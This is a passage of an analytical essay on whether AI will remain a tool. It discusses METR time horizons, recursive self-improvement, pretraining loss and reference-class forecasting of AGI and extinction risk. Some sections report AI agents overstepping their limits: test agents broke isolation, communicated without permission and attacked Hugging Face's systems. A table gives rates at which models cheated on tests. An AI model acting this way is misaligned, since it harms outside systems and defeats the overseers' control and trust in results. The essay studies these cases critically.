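Later events have partly supported the claim about learning. Language models acquired most of their range from a fixed collection of text, without acting in the world, much as one of Gwern's critics had expected. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes gains in coding and maths to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. So far, practice at acting has mattered more for improving models than for giving them their range.

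### Drexler's services

General ability might also not need a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University, proposed thinking of AI as a growing set of services, each with a limited job such as translating documents or designing circuits. He criticised researchers for picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals, when AI developers mostly make products that perform tasks. Developing new services is itself a job that a service could do, so together the services could eventually cover everything a general agent might do, with people deciding what to ask for. Agents would be one type of product among many, and AI could progress without them.

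Developers have not built general ability by combining separate services. Instead, one model now works in many fields. But the idea of limited jobs still applies, because a general model can do them too. In the Remote Labor Index, for example, an agent gets a client's brief and files, does the work and stops.

The difficulty is connecting the services. Launching a product, for example, takes market research, design, advertising and accounts. A person who carries the results from each service to the next is the slow step that Gwern's argument describes. If a program does this instead, the services together choose and carry out a series of steps towards a goal, which makes them an agent by the definition used here, even if each one is only a tool.

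### From answering to acting

In 2023 the typical AI product was a chatbot, which fitted Karnofsky's picture well. It was far more general than Google Maps, but it displayed text and waited. Programmers were already experimenting with giving a model a goal, having a second program run whatever command the model wrote, then feeding back the result and asking for the next command. Anthropic released a model in 2024 that could operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and coding agents became ordinary products in 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company's researchers were using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest spending on such agents at $23,000 a day.

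Karnofsky was right that calculating and executing are separate steps. But that separation also made it easy to turn a tool into an agent, because a programmer could take a model that displayed its answers and add a short program that carried them out.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of how much work agents can do this way. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the choice of task length. Agents often had the knowledge for each single step but failed to string many steps together. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has each agent attempt the same tasks several times. It fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

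chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is eight hours and k is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a sixteen-hour task.

| Model | Year | Time horizon |
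|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

The last figure comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would multiply the horizon by ten in a year.

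METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes how difficult a task is, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people. People often misread the horizon as the time an agent runs without help. The people METR times are new to the project, so an employee who knows it well might finish a one-week task in much less than a week.

The recent figures are very uncertain. METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on its earlier set of tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because there were too few long tasks to separate the best models. The new set has longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found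 that plausible errors in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours. The doubling time moved by less than 10%.

Even a firm doubling time doesn't mean ability grows steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

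Ordinary work is also harder than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents at OpenAI finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal company figures to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Faisal gives his results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates derived from METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

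Naam has shown that one can't use the chart to forecast what an agent will do in an office. But OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so the kind of evidence he prefers also shows agents taking on more unsupervised work. They are weakest at judging what is worth doing. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs good enough to use.

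### Choosing steps and choosing goals

A defender of the tool view can accept all of this and reply that agents still act only when someone starts them. OpenAI reported in September that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system. Even an agent that spends the night choosing and making fixes to a program is working on a program that a person chose.

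A person starts nearly all current agents, though some run on a schedule and other agents start some of them, so the person may be several steps back. In an online discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, one contributor suggested that an agent has its own goals while a tool has goals that someone else set. By that definition a guided missile is a tool, so a tool can still be dangerous. The contributor doubted that the distinction made any difference in a machine, since a program ordered to reach a goal may behave exactly like one that has the goal built in.

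In practice, agents have gone beyond their instructions even when a person chose their goal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had been communicating without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes similar revelations that summer about several leading firms, which often had not known what their agents were doing.

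The incident supports part of Hinton's argument, that a system able to set subgoals may adopt some that nobody wanted. It is not evidence that machines invent ultimate goals for themselves, because OpenAI started those agents and gave them their task.

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender (2026), writing in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, object to calling such a model "rogue". They blame the hacking on poor security and think the word shifts responsibility from a company to its product. They are right that the company is responsible, but it is still useful to know that the model exploits weak security when it finds it, which a calculator wouldn't do.

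### How much the conduct of agents varies

Some agents do this sort of thing far more than others. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes how often agents cheated across 25 test scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
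| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly eighty times the lowest. All five models are language models that can work as agents, so agency alone can't explain the difference. Google made both the third and the last model in the table, which suggests that the difference comes from how developers build and train each model. The three most capable models cheated least. This counts against the idea that agents must become less obedient as they become more capable, though these models may have cheated less partly because they could more often finish the task honestly.

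A low rate can still matter when an agent runs many times. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in a hundred runs is about 55%. These scenarios are tests, however, and the rate in everyday work could be higher or lower.

### What "stays a tool" can still mean

A person using a calculator starts it, sets its goal and chooses each step, so nobody needed to distinguish between the three. People still start coding agents and set their goals, but they no longer choose most of the steps. The prediction that AI will stay a narrow tool has therefore already failed for a large class of products.

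It is still unclear whether people will keep setting the goals and keep agents within limits, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by control. The history of calculators gives little support to the prediction that they will, because a calculator's limits were built into its circuits and nobody had to enforce them. An agent's limits depend on its training and on the access its operators allow, and either can fail. Forecasters could learn more from whether cheating rates fall in new models and whether companies notice when their agents break the rules.

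## Whether a machine can do the work that improves it

Narayanan says his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement interrupts it, so whether it holds depends largely on whether AI can do the research that produces better AI. Machines have helped people make and improve machines for three centuries without runaway acceleration. How reassuring that history is depends on what prevented the acceleration.

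### Older loops

In 1712 one of Thomas Newcomen's steam engines began pumping water out of a coal mine in the English Midlands. Drained mines could go deeper and produce more coal, which fueled the engines. But miners still dug the coal by hand, and having more coal didn't help anyone design a better engine. A century later, this loop between coal and engines had still not sped up much. In Crafts's figures for Lancashire mills, a steam horsepower cost about as much in 1830 as in 1800.

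Machine tools came closer to improving themselves. A screw-cutting lathe guides its cutter with a master screw, and the screws it makes can go into the next lathe. But the lathe also copies the faults of its master screw, so toolmakers such as Henry Maudslay, who built very accurate lathes in London around 1800, had to find and correct them.

Of the older loops, chip design is the most like AI research. A modern chip has billions of transistors, too many for anyone to draw. Engineers describe what the chip should do, and software works out where to put the parts and checks the result. That software runs on earlier chips, so improvements in chips help engineers design better ones. Even so, the time it took to double the number of transistors on a chip stayed at roughly two years for decades. People still had to write the design software and work out how to manufacture smaller transistors,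 and a new factory took years to build. Engelbart's tools had a similar limitation, since they helped his team more with typing than with inventing.

### What the last tenth is worth

Amdahl's law, which Gwern applied to people approving a machine's steps, also explains why these loops stayed slow. Suppose AI does a share f of a research project s times as fast as people would, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

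1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

For a project that takes people 100 days, and AI that works 100 times as fast, the results are:

| AI's share of the work | Days of human work | Days of AI work | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 0.9 | 9 times |
| 99% | 1 | 0.99 | 50 times |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 100 times |

If people still do a tenth of the work, even an infinitely fast AI could only make the project ten times faster. Automating that last tenth would add far more speed than automating the first nine-tenths did. The pump, the lathe and the chip-design program all left people to do the steps that limited the pace of improvement. Their history is good evidence that progress can stay steady when machines do part of the work of improving machines, but it is very little evidence about a machine that does all of that work, because no such machine has ever existed.

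The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks, done one after another. But researchers change their methods when a step becomes quicker. For instance, they might run a hundred versions of an experiment instead of carefully choosing one. They can also think about one project while agents work on another. Both habits make the gain larger than the formula predicts.

The formula also leaves out computing power. Testing an idea in AI usually means training a model on a large number of chips, and a researcher who thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for the training to finish. If waiting takes up 30% of a project's time and nobody can shorten it, the project can't go more than about 3.3 times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly.

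A hundredfold speed-up would also not be a runaway in itself. Good's 1965 argument requires each improvement to lead to the next, so the outcome depends on how much harder each one is to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its ability also doubles the speed at which it works. The first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. The pace stays constant if each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, and nobody knows whether AI research needs more or less than that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026) discusses an economic model of whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

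The supply of chips also matters. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some inventions bring large gains only in large training runs. In his made-up example, a new model design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Some of the progress credited to better ideas therefore depended on more chips, which software research can't supply. Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. He thinks the effect is small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do, presumably because training runs don't grow much in that time.

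### How much of the research AI does now

By July 2026 Anthropic had reported that contributors to its code were adding eight times as much per day as before AI. If they write no more by hand than they used to, AI must be producing at least seven-eighths of it. This doesn't mean they do eight times as much research. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) argues from the eightfold increase that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have plausibly made individual researchers there more than twice as productive. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If coding used to take 60% of a researcher's time and now goes eight times as fast, the researcher works 2.1 times as fast overall.

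OpenAI reported in September that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). This figure measures quantity, and three days of minor fixes may matter less than an hour spent choosing the right experiment. The share of tasks that agents finish alone is closer to the quantity used in the formula. In October, that share was 46% for OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks. If agents could do 46% of all research alone, even agents a hundred times as fast as people would not quite double the overall speed. The true share is probably lower for now, since agents finish fewer of the longer tasks.

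The work left to people seems to be mostly work that is hard to check. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents write papers on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. A company could automate nearly all its coding and still depend on people for the work that is hard to check.

Forecasts differ on how long that will last. In February 2026 Kwa described a simple model with eight adjustable numbers that predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. That would put AI research in the third row of the table, where people still account for about half the elapsed time.

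### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

If AI were already speeding up AI research, one would expect models to start improving faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that can look like a sign of this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, a number he thinks is key to understanding how AI advances.

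In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model reads "I really like" and gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, the loss for that word is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At 25%, it is 1.39. The model's loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average over a large body of text.

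One can turn a loss back into a typical probability for the correct next piece of text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of Pachocki's figures:

| Model or stage | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

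The improvements look small, but they are averages over every piece of text, and most pieces are easy to predict. Predicting the hard ones better can require a good deal of understanding, such as knowing what a program will do next.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A typical probability of 45% would rise to 46% in a year at the old rate and to about 53% at the new one.

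Recursive self-improvement could produce a change like this, but so could several other causes. Pretraining is a likely place for self-improvement to begin because success is easy to check. A researcher, human or AI, can alter the training method, train a small model and see whether the loss falls.

One is that OpenAI was catching up after a stall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. "Seven times faster" is therefore relative to a period when pretraining barely improved. In a forum comment, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and could apply two years of human research at once, using computing power it had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,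 had similarly described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. March 2026 is close to the bend in METR's chart.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* supports part of this account. It reports that Epoch AI's researchers estimated that GPT-5 used less computing power for pretraining than its predecessor, and that they expected GPT-6 to return to the older trend of ever larger runs. Even rich companies need time to build data centres. As Raschka points out, OpenAI's chart shows dates but not how much computing power each model used, so outsiders can't separate the effects of larger training runs from those of better methods.

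Better training data is another possible cause. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in data raised efficiency 12-fold, while improvements in the models themselves raised it 3.7-fold. The split may be different at OpenAI, which trains large models on private data. OpenAI also measures loss on a sample of its own code, so adding code to the training data could lower that loss without improving the model as much at everything else.

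The measurement may also be misleading. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so if the figures don't correct for a switch to longer tokens, they would hide some progress before 2026 and make the later acceleration look too large. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, although OpenAI admits that its sample of test text is small.

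Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a finished model can do. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss leaves out, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

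The opposite may have happened in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a December 5 research note from METR on why OpenAI's loss departed from its earlier trend while two broad indexes of capability did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If so, a model could get much better at predicting text without an equally large gain in its test scores.

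*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread, notes that Anthropic's models started to improve about twice as fast in late 2025. Some observers credited coding agents, but OpenAI's progress had accelerated by about as much in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and agents were not yet good enough to be responsible. Each company's progress accelerated once, so the thread's pseudonymous author suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came from the same change in training, made later. Epoch AI cautions that several changes coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

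Catch-up seems the best starting point for explaining OpenAI's figures, because it accounts for both the long stall and the date of the change. It can also be tested. A backlog of ideas and chips runs out, so the loss should soon fall more slowly again, whereas self-improvement should keep it falling as quickly or faster. Pachocki places the larger change in the future. According to overfeed.news, he wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, and Lorica adds that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to them.

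### Gradual and very fast

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that recursive self-improvement will arrive as a single event. In a passage of their original essay that AI Futures Project quotes, they note that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect the role of automation to keep growing gradually.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that more research won't bring proportionately more new ideas. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has since dominated the field for most of a decade. They cite a study of more than a billion citations by Johan Chu and James Evans, which found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more papers. Agents that learned research from existing papers might well follow the same fashions. On the other hand, a company can order a thousand agents to pursue unfashionable ideas without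 putting anyone's career at risk. The AI Futures Project accepts that conformity could hold back AI research, as it could any field, but sees no sign of this in the pace of progress so far.

The group also agrees that there will be no sudden break. Its forecasts use smooth curves, which it compares to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one beside it but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". The formula shows how gradual automation can produce such a steep rise. Suppose AI's share of research rises by one percentage point a month, from 90% to 100%, and AI works 100 times as fast as people. Research starts at 9 times its speed without AI and reaches 17 times after five months, 50 times after nine and 100 times after ten, so half of the final speed is gained in the last month. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that automation will increase gradually,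 AI companies could have very little warning of how fast their research was about to go.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a better case for calm. They think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, so faster progress in methods does not directly determine its effects. Narayanan argues that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Amdahl's law supports them, because speeding up one stage of a process can save only the time that stage took. If a new drug takes ten years, two for research and eight for trials and approval, instant research would still leave eight years. AI Futures Project replies that a superintelligent AI could help remove such obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. That might shorten the approval process, but patients' bodies would still take as long to respond to the drug.

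Narayanan's argument is convincing about jobs, because an employer has to adopt a system before it can replace anyone, but much less convincing about harm from machines that act without direction. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and Hugging Face had not adopted them. If a company's research suddenly sped up, it could be running far more capable agents before anyone outside the company knew they existed.

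## How much a past case should change a forecast

A forecaster who knows why engines and calculators stayed tools still has to decide how much that should change a forecast about AI. The usual method is to list past machines, work out what share of them became general agents, and start from that share. The result depends so heavily on which machines the list includes that two careful forecasters can differ by a factor of ten without either making a mistake.

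### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics could be true, yet they support opposite advice for an Englishman with tuberculosis. His doctor could look only at English people with tuberculosis, if enough of them have lived in Madeira. But the patient also has an age, a job and a family history, and each narrows the class further. The narrowest class contains only him, and his outcome is not yet known.

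Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class for which one has reliable statistics. That works well for life insurance, where even a narrow class may have thousands of members, but badly for a new kind of machine, because few past machines closely resemble it.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem also affects people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief rather than frequencies, since they too have to say which belief the evidence supports. He thinks probabilities are always relative to some condition. One can ask how likely a machine is to become a general agent given that it is an electrical appliance, or given that it is a neural network trained on text, but the machine may have no probability independent of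 such conditions. A forecaster still has to decide which of these conditional probabilities to act on.

GPT-6.2 Astra is an electrical machine, a computer program, a commercial product, a neural network trained on text, and the work of a company trying to build AGI. Hardly any electrical machines have ever chosen their own next step, but most leading language models of 2026 can once someone connects them to other software.

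*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. A bank with a million loans can check whether its predictions are accurate for groups such as young or self-employed borrowers, and correct them where they aren't. Nobody can do the same for a forecast of whether AI will remain a tool, because that is a single prediction.

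### Counting twenty machines

The forecast depends heavily on how past cases are counted. Here, a general agent means a machine that can do almost any mental job and see it through without a person choosing the steps. Today's coding agents don't meet that definition. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster lists 20 types of past machine, none of which became a general agent, and wants to estimate the chance that the next type will.

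The plain share is 0 out of 20, or zero. That can't be right, because the forecaster would also have got zero after looking at a single toaster. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a correction, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

chance of success next time = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

For 0 out of 20 this gives 1/22, or 4.5%. Laplace's rule starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. A common alternative, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) or Jeffreys prior, starts with more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. It amounts to adding half a success and half a failure to the counts, so the chance is 0.5/21, or 2.4%.

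One can also ask which success rates the record makes implausible. If the true rate were 10%, a run of 20 failures would still happen about 12% of the time, so the record hardly counts against it. The chance of such a run falls below 1% only for rates above about 21%, since 0.79²⁰ is roughly 0.01. Here are the same calculations for lists of other lengths:

| Types of machine, none of them general agents | Laplace's rule | Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior | Rates above this are implausible at the 1% level |
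|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | No limit |
| 1 | 33% | 25% | 99% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4.5% |

Going from 20 types to 100 cuts the forecast to less than a quarter of its previous value, even if the forecaster has learned nothing new. Newcomen's pump, Watt's engine and the steam locomotive could be counted as one type or three. Someone who counts desk calculators, pocket calculators and cash registers separately will get a lower chance of general AI than someone who counts them together, which is absurd. The formula also treats each case as independent, but the calculators and cash registers all stayed with arithmetic for the same reason.

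Reichenbach would advise narrowing the list to machines that resemble AI in the ways that matter. If the list includes only machines that can carry their skill over to new tasks, act without step-by-step direction and work on improving themselves, no engine, calculator or chess program qualifies. With no cases left, both rules give 50%. That figure comes entirely from the imaginary cases, so neither it nor the 1% is a finding about AI.

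### What the name of a class leaves out

Some classes have a base rate of zero by definition. If a machine started acting on its own account, people would stop calling it a tool and call it a robot or an agent. A class called "tools" would therefore contain only machines that stayed tools, even if half of all machines did not. Choosing cases by what they were when people built them avoids this problem. "Machines built to do calculations" is a fairer class because it includes the electronic computer, which went on to do much more than calculate.

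In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky also argues that forecasters should select past cases by the same criterion as the new one. He was answering a blogger, taw, who had grouped belief in an intelligence explosion with other "beliefs in coming of a new world" and given the class a success rate of 0%. That figure holds only if the class includes predictions of religious salvation but excludes predictions of the steam age. Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake by counting only inventions that changed the world, which guarantees a 100% success rate. Hanson's list of past jumps in economic growth has the same weakness when someone uses it to judge whether another jump will come.

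The everyday list also counts things nobody attempted as failures. No engineer has tried to make a toaster that could run a company, so toasters are not evidence that such attempts fail. A list of attempts to build general AI would be much shorter and more relevant. It too contains no complete success so far, but later projects improved on the methods of many earlier ones, which makes it hard to believe that every attempt has the same chance of success.

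People also forget awkward cases. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer and spread much faster than he intended. It was as narrow as a calculator, but nobody directed its steps. Few people who list past machines think of it, because it doesn't look like an appliance.

### Mixing classes

A forecaster doesn't have to choose a single class. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone considers two:

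- **The tool class** consists of past machines, and suggests a 2% chance of a general agent.
- **The research class** consists of ambitious goals that a well-funded field has pursued for decades, and suggests 40%.

The forecaster is 80% confident that the tool class is the better guide. The combined forecast is the weighted average:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6%

The research class contributes 8 percentage points of the 9.6% forecast. Halving the rate for the tool class, perhaps by listing many more appliances, would lower the forecast only to 8.8%, while halving the rate for the research class would lower it to 5.6%. Once a forecaster gives significant weight to a class with a high rate, adding more appliances to the tool class barely changes the forecast.

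New evidence should change the weights. Suppose a system learns to play unfamiliar games without instructions, and this is ten times likelier if the research class is the right guide. The forecaster multiplies each weight by how well its class predicted the result, which gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the tool class and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the research class. Dividing by their total, 2.8, turns these into weights again. The tool class now has 0.29 and the research class 0.71, so the forecast is

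0.29 × 2% + 0.71 × 40% = 29%

Someone who had started with 95% on the tool class would have raised their forecast from 3.9% to 15%. The same evidence has at least tripled both people's forecasts, but one is still twice the other.

Forecasters can easily count evidence twice. If the same system did well on a second test and the forecaster multiplied by ten again, the forecast would reach about 39%. But models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so much of the second result was predictable from the first, and its multiplier should be much smaller.

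Some forecasters average estimates using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low figures much more influence than the ordinary average does. In the example, it gives about 4% instead of 9.6%. This method can work well for pooling several people's opinions, but if the weights are the forecaster's own confidence that each class is the right guide, the rules of probability require the ordinary average.

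The weights aren't based on statistics, because there is no record of how often the tool class has been the better guide to inventions like AI. Writing the weights down is still useful because it lets two people who disagree find out whether they disagree about the past or about how closely AI resembles it.

### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, carried out this exercise for a more extreme outcome, human extinction caused by superhuman AI. He collected dozens of base rates in several classes, and found starting estimates for extinction by 2070 of anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines them. These are the averages within each class for a period of fifty years:

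| Reference class | Ordinary weighted average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| Other species, after a more capable one arrives | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Inventions that might have seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious product defects | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other known threats of human extinction | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

The ordinary average for the top row is more than a thousand times that for the bottom row. Even with the classes and weights fixed, his overall figure is about 4% using the ordinary average and 0.03% using the geometric average.

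Freitas-Groff's species class shows the reference class problem in real data, because the same extinctions give different rates depending on which species are counted as possible causes. About half of all species of megafauna, meaning very large animals such as mammoths, died out after humans arrived. If only humans are counted, the rate is 50%. There are eight living species of great ape, and he knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average for a great ape is 6.25%. Averaged over some 450 species of primate, it is 0.11%.

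He then had to decide how quickly AI would have its effects, since humans took many thousands of years to have theirs. If AI moved no faster than a biological species, the risk in the first fifty years would be close to zero. If its speed depended on how much computing it had done, fifty years could be enough for effects as large as those humans had on the megafauna. He weighted the two assumptions equally.

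His count of past inventions has the same problem as the list of 20 machines. He went through a timeline of inventions and picked those he could imagine leading to extinction. Using a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, he got a 5% chance of extinction per invention over fifty years when he counted by broad category, and 0.6% when he counted individual inventions. These figures correspond to nine categories and 81 inventions. Both counts had to include zero extinctions, because nobody would have survived to record one.

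A record without catastrophes is less reassuring than it looks, because of another kind of selection. Freitas-Groff points out that observers will always find themselves in a world whose older dangers didn't kill everyone. The effect is weaker for dangers that people created recently, such as nuclear weapons, because they have had less time to kill everyone.

Better data wouldn't have removed the need for judgement either. He extrapolated from reported deaths for AI systems so far to estimate the yearly chance of an incident that kills eight billion people. A bell curve gave zero, while a Pareto curve, which allows for rare enormous events, gave up to about 1 in 10,000. None of the curves passed a test of fit to the data, and he warns readers against relying on them.

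Freitas-Groff also estimated that AI might control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to people. This estimate is more relevant to whether AI will act on its own, but it includes AI that simply does much of the economy's work. For example, a factory that people run entirely through obedient AI agents could count towards the total.

He called the work rough and invited readers to change the weights. Its most useful result is probably showing which classes drive the estimate. A high estimate requires giving real weight to what humans did to other animals, or to a few broadly defined inventions, while a very low one requires giving real weight to other known threats such as asteroids. An asteroid can't respond when people try to stop it, as he notes, so a forecaster who expects AI to be an agent has a reason to give that class less weight.

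Experts have since become more worried. In September 2026, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* reported that Christiano, who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and be made safe, now saw a "meaningful risk" that people would soon lose control of it irreversibly. He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce that risk. A forecaster should treat his warning as one informed person's judgment of the present case, not as a base rate. It deserves some extra weight because he used to be more optimistic.

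### Dating general AI from four classes

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used past cases to estimate when AGI would arrive. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This definition covers what AI can do, but not whether anyone would let it act alone.

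Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Once a year, this person hears how many researchers and how much computing power the field has, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what this person should expect in 2021.

If each year counts as one attempt, Laplace's rule puts the chance of achieving general AI in 2021, after 64 failures, at 1/66, and the chance by the end of 2036 at about 20%. But the same rule would have given AI's founders a 50% chance in their first year and 91% within ten years, and ambitious research almost never succeeds that fast. The rule assumes no prior knowledge, and people in 1956 already knew something about how long hard projects take.

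He therefore replaced the 50% with a lower chance for the first year, which he chose by looking at past research. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the rule becomes

chance in a given year = 1 ÷ (300 + years of failure so far)

The yearly chance of AGI is then 1/364 for 2021, and the yearly chances add up to about 4% by 2036. Decades of failure lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, so the failures alone can't justify a forecast much lower than 4%. Someone who makes such a forecast must have expected AGI to take many centuries even before research began.

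Davidson drew on four reference classes to set the first-year chance. The summary that Open Philanthropy published gives these limits, before any allowance for how fast AI research was growing:

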